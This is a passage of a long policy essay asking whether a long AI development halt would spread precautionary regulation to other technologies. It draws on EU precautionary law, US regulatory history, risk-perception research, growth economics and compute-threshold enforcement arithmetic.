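That test is harsh because it counts only complete reversals. Europe became relatively stricter on 21 of the 100 risks, and most of those changes would fit Vogel's account too. He could add that a random sample includes many risks that voters never think about, whereas a long AI halt would be one of the most prominent policies of its time. The famous disputes he studied may resemble a halt more than a typical risk does. But he chose them knowing how most had turned out, so they can't show how often rules on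 prominent risks change in the same direction. The evidence in both books best fits a limited cluster. European rules on food, chemicals and the environment tightened together from the late 1980s, often under pressure from the same green parties and campaign groups, while most other rules did not.

### How the precautionary principle moved through EU law

The precautionary principle began as an environmental idea and now applies to much of EU law. In 1976 a West German government report called for *Vorsorge*, or foresight, in environmental policy. During the 1980s German officials used the idea to justify cuts in sulphur emissions, before scientists understood why the country's forests were dying. The Maastricht Treaty, in force from 1993, made the principle a basis of the EU's environmental policy but did not mention it anywhere else.

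The EU extended the precautionary principle to food and health without changing the treaty. In 1998 its highest court upheld a ban on exports of British beef because of the great uncertainty about the risk, though it did not name the principle. In February 2000 the European Commission announced that the principle also covered human, animal and plant health. The member states' governments agreed with the Commission in a resolution at Nice that December, and suggested considering later whether to write this into the treaty.

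In a ruling excerpted by Lexploria, judges reasoned that the precautionary principle must also apply when the EU protects health through its farm policy. They argued that EU environmental policy rests on the principle and aims partly to protect human health, and that the treaty requires the EU to build environmental protection into its other policies. In September 2002, a court used the principle to uphold a ban on certain antibiotics in animal feed, according to Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002). The judges feared that bacteria in farm animals would become resistant to the drugs and pass that resistance on to people.

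Two months later, the same court described precaution as a general principle of EU law in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), a case about slimming pills. Ferri notes in *The 'Antechamber' of Emergencies* that the treaties still state the principle only in their article on the environment, although governments relied on it to justify restrictions during the Covid pandemic.

A legal principle was therefore extended from smokestacks to slimming pills in 26 years. This is one of the best examples for critics of an AI halt. Judges later cited the same principle when they put gene-edited crops under the rules for genetically modified ones. But all of these uses concern health or nature, and the environmental article already named human health as one of its aims. Extending the principle from AI to batteries would be a larger step.

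Some of the strict rules that people associate with the precautionary principle had other causes. The European Community banned growth hormones in beef in 1985 and adopted special rules for genetically modified crops in 1990, before the Maastricht Treaty added the principle to EU law. The public already wanted such rules, and the principle gave governments a better way to defend them in court.

How much the principle restricts also depends on who applies it. *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle in European Union* (Garnett and Parsons, 2017) examined 15 laws and court decisions. Legislators did not consistently follow the Commission's guidance to weigh costs and benefits and to review precautionary measures as evidence improves. Judges were more consistent, and generally wanted plausible evidence of a hazard before accepting a precautionary measure. Even in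 the slimming pill case, the court annulled the decisions that had taken the companies' products off the market. So the principle's wording spread widely, but the version that reached the courts was often closer to the weak form of precaution than to the strong one.

### Why so many American rules tightened in the 1970s

American nuclear regulation grew fastest in a decade when Congress was also tightening the rules on many other hazards. Between 1969 and 1976, Congress passed major laws on environmental reviews, air pollution, workplace safety, water pollution, consumer products and toxic chemicals. The overlap in dates is not enough to show that fear of reactors led to the other laws.

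The order of events suggests a common cause instead. Vogel lists the scandals that alarmed Americans, and three of the earliest had nothing to do with reactors: thalidomide, the pesticides described in Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), and the dangerous cars described in Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965). New campaign groups grew quickly in the years that followed, while Congress and the courts gave them more ways to challenge regulators. In the best-documented case of spread from this period, caution spread to nuclear power rather than from it. The Calvert Cliffs ruling, which held up reactor licensing, applied a general environmental law that Congress had passed in 1969.

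A common cause can easily look like spread. Suppose that a protest movement is strong in half of all decades and weak in the other half. In each decade, the government decides independently whether to tighten nuclear rules and whether to tighten chemical rules, and the probability of each is 80% when the movement is strong and 20% when it is weak. Chemical rules would then tighten in 68% of the decades in which nuclear rules did, but in only 32% of the others, even though blocking the nuclear rules would not have stopped the chemical ones.

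To separate spread from general caution, researchers would need cases in which something other than public opinion decided whether a country restricted a technology, perhaps a close vote or a court ruling on a technicality. If rules on other technologies then tightened more where the restriction had narrowly passed than where it had narrowly failed, that would be evidence of spread. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for nuclear power.

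A movement can also carry restrictions from one field to another, which makes it harder to distinguish spread from a common cause. Nader sued General Motors for having private detectives investigate him, settled for $425,000 in 1970, and put the money into his consumer campaigns. In 1974 he organized a national conference against nuclear power. A campaign that won an AI halt might likewise use its money and reputation to seek restrictions on another technology. It might also disband. Many of the people who want to stop superintelligence, including Yudkowsky and Soares, want more nuclear plants.

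The movement of the 1970s also did not want more rules of every kind. Consumer groups supported abolishing airline price controls in 1978, when safety regulation was growing fastest. A believer in the single-dial view, which holds that one general attitude determines how much human activity a society allows, could reply that fare controls have little to do with precaution. That is fair, but it means that the attitude determines something narrower.

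### Do people who fear one technology also fear others?

Some people worry more than others about risks in general. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg found that people who rate one hazard as very risky tend to rate others that way too. He treated this general sensitivity as one of three main influences on how people judge a risk, along with their attitude to the technology and any specific fear it arouses, such as a fear of radiation.

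This doesn't show that fear spreads, because an anxious person may worry about both reactors and vaccines without either worry having caused the other. A ban on reactors might not make that person more afraid of vaccines.

With nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules, researchers could watch for caution spreading as it happened. In the early 2000s many scientists and officials feared that Europeans would reject it as they had rejected genetically modified food. There were some early signs of this. George Gaskell and colleagues reported in 2005 that about half of Americans expected nanotechnology to improve their lives, compared with under a third of Europeans. They attributed the gap to broader attitudes, such as Europeans' greater concern about technology's effects on the environment. But most of the other Europeans said they didn't know, and very few expected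 harm.

The backlash against nanotechnology never came. Terre Satterfield and colleagues combined 22 surveys from several countries in 2009 and found that people who thought nanotechnology's benefits outweighed its risks outnumbered those who thought the opposite by three to one. About 44% were unsure. Nanotechnology mostly reached the public in products such as sunscreen and stain-resistant trousers, and no large company tried to introduce it quickly into the food supply, so it may have been an easy test of whether people are wary of new technologies in general.

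Europeans also distinguish sharply between technologies. In a 2010 survey for the European Commission, 87% expected solar energy to improve life over the next twenty years, compared with 53% for biotechnology and 39% for nuclear energy. These figures would be much closer if people had a purely general attitude to technology.

People do seem to carry a political outlook from one technology to the next. In 2009 the legal scholar Dan Kahan and colleagues published an experiment on more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little about nanotechnology. Those who received no information mostly held similar views of its risks, whatever their values. Among those who read a short, balanced description, people who valued individual freedom and respected hierarchy became more favorable, while people who valued equality and community became more worried. The same values divide Americans over nuclear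 power.

But the more worried group changes with the subject. When Kahan and colleagues asked about the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cancer, people with hierarchical and individualist values thought the vaccine riskier than others did. If each side has its own list of things to fear, an AI halt might lead one side to extend its list and the other to resist, rather than simply make everyone more cautious. A halt that both sides support, as many campaigners want, might not fit either list.

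Recent American surveys also show attitudes to AI and nuclear power moving in opposite directions. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Support for building more nuclear plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. Growing concern about AI evidently did not prevent nuclear power, an older and much-feared technology, from gaining support.

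Pew's respondents even distinguished between uses of AI. About three-quarters would give it at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and two-thirds in developing medicines, but two-thirds wanted it to play no part in judging whether two people could fall in love. These answers suggest that many people could support a ban on superintelligence and still want AI in hospitals. They don't show how opinion would change after the government had spent ten years treating AI as too dangerous to develop. People can come to believe something is dangerous because the law restricts it, and nobody has yet been able to survey a country with a long AI halt.

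### Does worry spread or run out?

Some psychologists have suggested that caution about AI could make people less cautious about other things. On this view, people have a "finite pool of worry", so when one concern grows, others shrink. The psychologist Elke Weber, who helped popularize the idea, cites a study of farmers in Argentina. When they became more worried about the climate, they became less worried about politics, although the political situation had not improved.

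A long AI halt might reduce the public's appetite for restricting other technologies if people have a limited amount of worry, but evidence from the Covid pandemic, a large natural test of that idea, went mostly against it. Researchers questioned 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that their concern about climate change had fallen. Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues later concluded that people have limited attention but not limited worry. As Covid cases rose, people paid less attention to climate change, but those who worried more about Covid did not worry less about the climate.

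A 1983 experiment found that worry about one risk can spread to others. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky had people read a newspaper-style account of someone's death and then estimate how many people die each year from various causes. The story raised their estimates even for unrelated causes. For example, reading about a murder affected estimates for disease as well as for violence. This looks a little like general caution, but the experiment measured the effect of a sad story on people's mood within a single session, so it can't show that a policy would have such an effect for years.

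In politics, limited attention may matter more than limited worry. Legislators have only so many hours for hearings, and campaign groups have only so many staff. A fight over an AI halt could therefore delay new restrictions on biotechnology or drones, but it could equally delay the loosening of existing rules, such as a law to speed up reactor licensing. This effect would mostly disappear once the halt was in force and had its own agency.

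### What the words in books can tell us

Counting words is another way to look for a general culture of caution. In January 2024 John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* used Google's collection of scanned books to track language in Western countries over several centuries. He found that words about progress, improvement and the future had become about 25% less common since the 1960s, while words about threats, risks and worries had become several times more common. He drew on work by Ali Almelhem and colleagues, who had analyzed 173,031 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They found that writing about science and industry grew more optimistic about progress before and during the Industrial Revolution.

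The timing fits a broad change in attitudes that began before most nuclear rules tightened. If the change is real, it supports the idea that societies can become more cautious in general. It is much weaker evidence that restricting one technology makes them more cautious, because the language seems to have been changing already.

Part of the apparent change may also come from the mix of books, because Google's collection includes a growing share of scientific and medical writing. Doctors began to use the phrase "risk factor" widely after a 1961 study of heart disease. Suppose that medical texts use the word "risk" 400 times per million words and all other books use it 10 times. If the share of medical texts rises from 5% to 15%, the word becomes 2.3 times as common in the whole collection, even if no writer has become more anxious. The collection also counts each book once, regardless of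 how many people read it. And the word "risk" doesn't always express worry, as when an author writes that a new drug reduces the risk of a stroke.

### How long East German attitudes lasted

Barnett compares the lasting damage from enforcing an AI pause to the political legacy of East Germany. Economists have studied that legacy in detail because Germany was divided for about forty years and then reunited under one set of laws.

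Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used a large survey that asked Germans who should provide for people who are old, sick or out of work. East Germans were much more likely than West Germans to say the state, even after allowing for their lower incomes. The gap narrowed between 1997 and 2002, and at that rate it would take 20 to 40 years to close. About a third of the narrowing came from older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest came from people changing their minds.

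Some of the gap may have existed before communism. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) found that the regions that became East Germany already had more industrial workers and stronger support for left-wing parties before the war. About a fifth of the population also left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left probably liked the regime less than those who stayed. The regime's effect on attitudes was therefore smaller than a simple comparison of East and West suggests.

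Surveillance itself seems to have done lasting harm. Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch compared neighboring East German counties with different numbers of secret police informers. Long after reunification, people in the more heavily watched counties trusted others less, took less part in politics and earned less. This supports Barnett's fear about a pause that requires a police state, but it has little bearing on a halt that inspectors could enforce at a few hundred data centers.

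These studies suggest that institutions can change attitudes for a generation, but that the attitudes fade once the institutions are gone. East Germany is also an extreme case, because the state ran the schools, the newspapers and nearly every workplace. An AI halt would directly affect a few companies and their researchers. Its effect on everyone else would probably be much weaker, unless enforcement extended to ordinary people's computers.

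East Germany's effect on people's willingness to take risks did not last as long as its effect on trust. Guido Heineck and Bernd Süssmuth (2013) found that East Germans were still less trusting than West Germans twenty years after reunification. East Germans had also been somewhat more willing to take risks, but that difference had disappeared by then.

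## Has regulation slowed technological progress as a whole?

The harm from spreading precautionary regulation would depend on how much regulation slows innovation across a whole economy. By several measures, technological progress in rich countries slowed after about 1970, while safety and environmental rules were multiplying. The slowdown has several plausible causes, including these rules, which critics of an AI halt often blame. Estimates of how much regulation reduces economic growth range from almost nothing to two percentage points a year.

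### What has slowed down

American output per hour grew by nearly 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, and by about 1.5% a year from then until the mid-1990s. Computers and the internet brought a decade of growth close to 3%. By 2005 the rate had fallen back to about 1.5%, and it stayed there until the pandemic. Since then it has been around 2%.

Output per hour also rises when companies buy more machines. To isolate technology, economists calculate growth in total factor productivity, which is the output growth left after accounting for extra labor and capital. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, estimates that total factor productivity grew by 1.89% a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.57% from 1970 to 1994, 1.03% from 1994 to 2004 and 0.40% from 2004 to 2014.

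Americans also started fewer businesses. New workplaces made up 13.7% of the total in 1980 and 11.7% just before the 2008 recession, according to Goldschlag and Tabarrok's *Is regulation to blame for the decline in American entrepreneurship?* (2018). Companies also created and cut jobs more slowly. The Joint Economic Committee's *Entrepreneurship and the Decline of American Growth* (2022), a report by Republicans in Congress, links the decline to slower economic progress and recommends that policymakers remove barriers to starting a business.

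This series has since partly recovered. Americans filed about 3.5 million applications to form businesses in 2019 and more than 5 million a year from 2021. Most applicants never hire anyone, but the number of new employers also rose while the federal government was adding rules. A low start-up rate isn't always bad news. Goldschlag and Tabarrok point out that workers may change jobs less often because they found suitable ones sooner, and that some people start a business only because nobody will hire them.

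Research has become less productive by one common measure. In 2020 the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which divides the growth rate of a technology by the number of people working to improve it. For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, the number of researchers had grown 23-fold since the 1930s while economic growth had slowed. Growth per researcher had therefore fallen by a factor of about 41, halving every 13 years. These figures end before AI began to do research.

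The most disputed series concerns how far new work replaces old work. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become much less disruptive. They assumed that after a real breakthrough, researchers cite the new paper and stop citing the older work it built on. Suppose that *a* later papers cite only the new paper, *b* cite both it and something in its reference list, and *c* cite only the works in its reference list. The new paper's score is

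(*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*),

which runs from −1 to 1. Across 45 million papers, the average score fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field.

A paper with no recorded references scores 1, because *b* and *c* must then be zero. Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that many of these papers do have references that are missing from the data, and that such gaps are more common among older papers. The gaps can make average scores fall even if science hasn't changed. Suppose that papers with recorded references always score 0.05 on average. If the share of papers without them falls from 20% to 2%, the overall average falls from 0.24 to 0.07. Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline to these gaps. Funk's team answered in 2025 that a substantial decline remained when they removed the papers without recorded references and used their critics' method.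 Disruptiveness has probably fallen, but the 90% figure is unreliable.

### Blaming rules and fear

J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who has written about nanotechnology, makes the fullest case that regulation and fear caused the slowdown. His book *Where Is My Flying Car?* reviews the predictions of mid-twentieth-century science fiction writers. Many predictions that needed little energy, such as pocket telephones, came true or were too timid, while those that needed a lot, such as flying cars and cities on the Moon, mostly failed. Hall calculates that the energy available to people grew by about 7% a year for some three centuries, then stopped growing at that rate in the 1970s. He blames a culture that came to fear powerful technology, the rules and lawsuits that followed, and government research funding that rewarded caution.

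Energy use per person in the United States is about a fifth below its 1970s peak. But oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74, which would have reduced energy use under any regulations, and more efficient cars and refrigerators let people use less without giving up much. Regulation also explains only part of the cost of nuclear power, Hall's most important example.

Small aircraft allow a better test of his argument. American factories delivered almost 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits over crashes, some involving planes that were decades old. In 1994 Congress barred most suits over planes more than 18 years old, and deliveries recovered to about 3,000 a year by 2007. The lawsuits evidently reduced production, but most of it never came back, so fuel prices, taxes and competition from used planes probably mattered as well.

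Peter Thiel, a venture capitalist who co-founded PayPal, has argued since about 2011 that governments left software alone while restricting energy, transport and medicine so heavily that engineers could make progress only with computers. He also attributes the slowdown partly to culture, saying that Americans became "indefinite" optimists, who expect the future to be better but have no particular plan for making it so. In a 2025 interview with the *New York Times*, he also said that fear of catastrophes, including ones caused by AI, could lead people to accept a world government that stopped technological progress in the name of safety.

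*The Enemies of Progress*, an essay that takes up Thiel's idea, compares regulation to a spider's web that catches later inventors. In its account, rules written for other fields limit the energy that scientists in a new field can use or what they can sell. The essay's examples for AI are energy permits, copyright and discrimination law. It doesn't measure how much this matters. Its claim that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission banned new plants for 50 years is exaggerated, since the agency licensed many reactors in the 1980s and later approved Vogtle.

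The economist Mancur Olson proposed a slower process that doesn't depend on fear. In any country that stays stable for a long time, more and more groups organize to protect their interests, and each obtains a few rules. Goldschlag and Tabarrok compare these rules to pebbles tossed into a stream, where one makes no difference but enough will form a dam. If Olson was right, rules would pile up in many industries at once without spreading from one to another.

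### Harder ideas and inventions that happen only once

Bloom and his colleagues offer a different explanation, that people find the easy ideas first. Chips are evidence against blaming regulation alone, because nobody needed a license to sell a faster processor, yet each improvement took more researchers than the last. Improvements in crop yields and medicine also took more and more researchers.

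Regulation could still have contributed to the slowdown. Chip companies kept up their pace by hiring many more researchers, which made sense because they could sell what those researchers invented. A company that expects regulators to block its product has no reason to do the same. Regulation could therefore affect which fields get more research, even if ideas get harder to find in every field.

Rules can also make each researcher less productive. Jack Scannell and colleagues calculated in 2012 that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They listed increasingly cautious regulators as one of four main causes. Another was that a new drug has to improve on all the effective older drugs, which are now cheap. The decline seems to have stopped around 2010, though the basic requirements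 for approval did not change much.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Gordon argues that the rapid progress of 1920–70 was the exception. He attributes it to a group of great inventions from the late nineteenth century, including electric power, the internal combustion engine and running water. People could get the main benefits of these inventions only once. Running water ended the work of carrying water into the house, and no later improvement in plumbing can save that labor again. Travel sped up from the pace of a horse to that of a jet airliner by 1958 and has not gotten faster since.

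Airliner speeds also partly support Hall, because the United States banned supersonic flight over land. Gordon's forecasts also deserve some caution, because output per hour has so far grown somewhat faster than the 1.2% a year he expected for 2015 to 2040.

The timing of the slowdown doesn't settle whether regulation caused it. Productivity growth also fell in Western Europe and Japan after 1973, which suggests a cause that rich countries shared. That cause could have been a shortage of great inventions, the price of oil, or the environmental rules that most of these countries were adding. American productivity growth then sped up from 1995 to 2004, while federal rules continued to accumulate. Evidently a strong new technology can raise productivity growth even as rules increase, but growth might have been faster still without the added rules.

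### Did start-ups decline most where rules grew most?

If regulation caused the decline in new businesses, industries that gained many rules should have lost more start-ups than those that gained few. Goldschlag and Tabarrok tested this across 75 American industries from 1999 to 2013. Tabarrok, a colleague of Cowen and Hanson at George Mason University, often argues for less regulation, so he had no obvious reason to want their result.

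They measured regulation with RegData, a database that counts words such as "must" and "prohibited" in the federal rulebook. Software estimates how likely each part of the rulebook is to concern each industry, and these probabilities determine how much each word counts towards that industry's total. In their main test,

start-up rate = *b* × log(regulation) + industry effect + year effect.

The industry effect accounts for lasting differences between industries, such as restaurants opening more often than steel mills, and the year effect removes the influence of booms and recessions. If rules discourage start-ups, *b* should be negative. Goldschlag and Tabarrok estimated it at 0.66, which is slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

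They then looked for effects that took up to two years to appear, for separate effects on small and large firms, and for effects of rules that reached an industry through its suppliers or customers. They also compared industries over the whole 14 years. They found no harmful effect large enough to explain the decline. Start-ups had become rarer in lightly regulated industries as well as heavily regulated ones.

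The result's margin of error is wide enough that doubling regulation could lower the start-up rate by as much as one percentage point, half the fall between 1980 and the 2008 recession. James Bailey and Diana Thomas reached a different conclusion from similar data for 1998 to 2011, finding fewer new firms where regulation had grown. The best-supported rival explanation for the falling start-up rate is slower workforce growth, which by one estimate accounts for more than half of the decline.

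The year effect is the study's biggest limitation on the question of spread. If the whole country became more cautious and every industry suffered equally, the year effect would account for the harm and *b* would still be zero. The study also leaves out state laws, local building rules and lawsuits, and it could not detect an industry that never existed, such as the one that would have made Hall's flying cars.

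### French firms that stop at 49 employees

When a French company hires its fiftieth employee, it has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and meet many other requirements. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, used this threshold to test whether regulation discourages companies from inventing. A company with 48 employees differs little from one with 52, except that the smaller company would soon come under the heavier rules if it grew.

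France has unusually many companies just below the 50-employee threshold, and fewer of them innovate than one would expect from their size. To check whether regulation was responsible, Aghion and colleagues looked at how companies responded when demand in their export markets grew for reasons outside their control. Most patented more. Those just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because a successful invention would have pushed them over it.

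By one estimate, based on a model of the whole economy, France's rules for companies above a certain size work like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation by 5.7%, enough to lower the country's growth from 1.7% to 1.6% a year. Most of the loss comes from companies already past the size threshold, because the rules still reduce what they gain from growing.

This is some of the best evidence that regulation can slow innovation, though it concerns labor law, which has nothing to do with fear of technology. But the rules reduced only minor improvements. The most original patents, which other inventors later cited often, did not decline. This may be because a company that will cross the threshold anyway wants an invention big enough to make crossing it worthwhile. The effect may also differ between laws. Earlier studies that Aghion and colleagues cite found that some protections against dismissal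 increased innovation, and one found that such protections reduced radical inventions but not minor ones.

### Estimates for whole economies

Several economists have tried to estimate the effect of all regulation at once. Statistics Canada's *Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* (2025) counts about 234,000 federal requirements in 2006 and 321,000 in 2021, a rise of 37%. It compares companies in industries whose requirements grew at different rates. It estimates that the new requirements lowered business output growth by 1.7 percentage points in total, or about 0.1 points a year. It also estimates that they reduced the share of new companies in 2021 by about one percentage point and had a small effect on output per worker.

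The paper's calculation of that total is questionable. It reports that a 1% increase in requirements is associated with annual output growth 0.044 percentage points lower. Multiplying this by the paper's weighted increase of 39% gives a reduction of 1.7 points a year by 2021, not 1.7 points over fifteen years. An effect that large is hard to believe, which suggests that the estimate includes the effects of something besides regulation. Unlike Goldschlag and Tabarrok, the paper doesn't control for each year separately when it estimates growth, so anything else that gradually slowed Canadian companies could look like an effect of increasing regulation.

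The number of requirements is also a poor measure of how strict they are. In the same years, an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) index of how far rules restrict competition fell slightly for Canadian energy, transport and telecommunications. Since 1975 it had fallen by about 70%. Canadian airlines, for example, have to follow more safety rules than they once did, but the government no longer keeps new airlines out.

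The most widely quoted American estimate is much higher. Bentley Coffey, Patrick McLaughlin and Pietro Peretto concluded that federal rules added since 1980 had lowered growth by 0.8 percentage points a year, and that without them the economy would have been about 25% larger in 2012, or some $13,000 more per person. They combined the RegData counts with a model in which rules distort companies' investment and the distortions accumulate. President Trump's economic advisers relied on the working paper in a 2017 report on deregulation, and an academic journal published it in 2020.

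The economist Menzie Chinn, who criticized that use of the estimate, also doubts the method behind it. Chinn notes that models of this kind are sensitive to their assumptions in *A Curiously Non-Quantitative Assessment of Deregulation Effects on Economic Growth*. The estimate comes from comparing the actual economy with a simulated one in which regulation stayed at its 1980 level. The actual economy took 28 years to fall clearly below the simulated range, and did so in 2008, the year of the financial crisis. Chinn therefore suspects that the model counted the effect of a recession as an effect of regulation.

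Two other estimates are at least as large. John Dawson and John Seater counted pages of federal rules and concluded in 2013 that the rules added since 1949 had lowered growth by about two percentage points a year. If so, Americans would have been more than three times as rich by 2011 without them, which few economists believe. Coffey and McLaughlin, in *Regulation and Economic Growth*, studied the Canadian province of British Columbia, where a government elected in 2001 got rid of about 36% of the province's rules. They credit this with raising growth by roughly one percentage point a year. But the same government cut income taxes by a quarter, and the province benefited from a boom in commodity prices.

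Small differences in growth become large when they last. If an economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year and regulation lowers this by *d*, its output after 40 years, as a share of what it would have been, is

((1.02 − *d*) / 1.02)<sup>40</sup>.

| Estimate | Growth lost each year | Output after 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues, French labor rules | 0.1 points | 4% lower |
| *Regulatory Accumulation, Business Dynamism and Economic Growth in Canada* | 0.1 points | 4% lower |
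| Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto, US federal rules | 0.8 points | 27% lower |
| Dawson and Seater, US federal rules | 2 points | 55% lower |

These figures leave out most of what the rules were meant to achieve, because measures of output don't directly count cleaner air or longer lives.

An AI halt could be responsible only for the rules it added, whereas the French figure covers one set of rules and the others cover decades of rule-making. Suppose caution spread from AI and left other industries with 10% more rules than they would otherwise have had. The Canadian estimate would then imply that annual growth fell by about 0.03 percentage points, a loss of 1% of output after 40 years. American federal restrictions rose by roughly 80% between 1980 and 2012, so the estimate by Coffey, McLaughlin and Peretto would imply a fall of about 0.1 points, or 4% of output over the same 40 years.

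This estimate could be much too low if the added rules were unusually severe. A database that counts words gives a ban on a whole technology about the same weight as a record-keeping requirement, and the restrictions that critics fear most might take up only a sentence or two of law.

### Safety as something that richer people buy

Rules can also get stricter in every field because people have grown richer. Charles Jones (2016) uses a mathematical model in *Life and Growth* to argue that a rich society may reasonably prefer safety to faster growth in consumption.

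Jones starts with a formula for how much a person enjoys life at a level of consumption *c*:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ).

Here γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. If γ is high, a second car adds far less to someone's life than the first did. The constant *ū* makes life worth living even when γ is above 1 and the other term is therefore negative. From this, Jones derives the value of a year of life, as a multiple of what the person consumes in a year:

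*ū* · *c*<sup>γ−1</sup> + 1 / (1 − γ).

When γ is below 1, *ū* can be set to zero, and this multiple is the same at every income. When γ is above 1, the multiple rises with income because additional goods add less and less to each year, so rich people gain more from extra years than from more goods in each year.

If γ is 2 and *ū* is 4, the expression becomes 4*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption in units of $20,000. In a country where people consume $20,000 a year, *c* is 1 and a year of life is worth 3 times a year's consumption, or $60,000. Where they consume $60,000, *c* is 3 and a year of life is worth 11 times a year's consumption, or $660,000. People in the second country consume three times as much but value a year of life eleven times as highly.

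Now suppose that both countries can pursue research that will raise consumption by 2% if it succeeds but has a probability π of killing everyone. In Jones's model the research is worth doing approximately when

0.02 > π / (1 − π) × (value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption).

The poorer country should accept a risk of up to about 1 in 150, and the richer one no more than about 1 in 550. People in the richer country have more to lose and less to gain, so they would choose stricter rules for reactors, drugs and AI alike, without anyone becoming more anxious or any rule spreading from one field to another.

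In this simple version, a society that becomes rich enough stops doing research altogether. In Jones's fuller model, research continues because it can also save lives. Scientists and workers move from consumer goods to things like medicines, airbags and pollution filters, and growth in ordinary consumption slows, perhaps from 4% a year to 1%. Total output, which includes those things, eventually grows as fast as before. This shift happens only if γ is above about 1.3. If the model is right, part of what looks like stagnation would be a change in what people want inventors to work on.

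The evidence for such a high γ is mixed. Jones cites two studies in which the value people put on their lives rose about twice as fast as income over time, which implies a γ of about 2. A review of many studies found that this value rose more slowly than income. The shift of research toward health fits his account better. Health's share of American research spending grew from about 7% in 1960 to 25% in 2007, and medical devices and drugs grew from about 4% of American patents in 1963 to 13% in 1999. But governments also paid for a growing share of health care in those years, which would have attracted researchers anyway.

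Wealth probably doesn't explain all of the increase in caution. *The Rising Premium of Life Part 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people also avoid risks when doing so costs them nothing. If income explained everything, poor families today should behave like rich families of the past, yet the post argues that rich children in 1970 had more freedom to roam than poor children have now. Its writer guesses that income explains most of the growth in spending on safety but only 10% to 40% of such changes in behavior. The writer also sees a 35% chance that people have become more averse to every kind of risk, including financial and social risk. These are one person's estimates, but if people have become more cautious in general, Jones's model leaves out something important.

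Wealth also grew too gradually to explain the sudden growth of American regulation in the 1970s. Consumption per person rose by roughly 30% in the decade to 1975. In the example above, a 30% rise from $20,000 would increase the value of a year of life from 3 times consumption to 4.2 times, too little to explain how fast nuclear rules multiplied. Wealth may have made people receptive to stricter rules, but scandals and campaigns probably determined when the rules arrived.

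If Jones is right, rules on other technologies would tighten even without an AI halt, because people would still be getting richer. A halt that slowed income growth might delay stricter rules elsewhere, contrary to what its critics predict.

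## How could an AI halt reach other technologies, and could it be written to prevent that?

A long AI halt could reach other technologies in five main ways. Enforcers might have to widen it as training gets cheaper. Scientists in other fields would have to work without better AI. Legislators might copy the new agency or treaty for biotechnology or robotics, and some of the halt's supporters might demand broader restrictions in return for their votes. Inspectors might need powers over chips, factories and laboratories. Careful drafting could prevent some of these effects, though it would usually reduce safety somewhat.

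### A limit that has to keep falling

Most proposed halts would limit the computing that developers may use to train a model, because inspectors can measure computing more easily than a model's abilities. California's 2025 safety law, for example, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A training run of that size would take 90 days on about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if each chip averaged 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second.

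Developers keep finding methods that produce an equally capable model with less computing. If the amount needed halves every year, a government that wants to hold ability fixed has to lower a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to

10<sup>26</sup> / 2<sup>10</sup> ≈ 10<sup>23</sup>

within ten years. That is about a thousandth of the original limit, and 31 chips could reach it in 90 days.

The actual rate seems to be faster. Anson Ho and colleagues, working with the research institute Epoch AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

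| Time for the computing needed to halve | Limit after ten years | H100 chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 2.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 85 |
| 12 months | 10<sup>23</sup> | 31 |
| 8 months | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1 |
| 5 months | 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 chip, for about four hours |
| 80 months (progress ten times slower) | 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | about 11,000 |

At the central estimate of eight months, a single chip could exceed the limit after ten years. Universities, hospitals and film studios own such chips, so inspectors would have to watch far more than AI companies, as Hanson warns. The table assumes that nobody improves on the H100, and better chips would make the problem worse.

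The trend may not apply to small computers, though. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimated that about 90% of this progress depends on large-scale computing. If so, the new methods help someone with one chip much less than they help a company with 30,000, and the limit could fall more slowly.

A halt might also slow the research itself, as in the table's last row. In Plan S, the AI Futures Project's alternative to Plan A, all major countries ban AI research, and it becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. The AI Futures Project expects this to make progress at least ten times slower. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favorable review, doubts that a taboo would be enough. It expects that such a slowdown would require fairly massive AI-assisted surveillance and that people would constantly dispute where permitted research ends.

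The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues combines both approaches. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, make countries account for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, and restrict research into better methods. This would affect many more organizations at the start, but the limit would not have to be lowered as much later.

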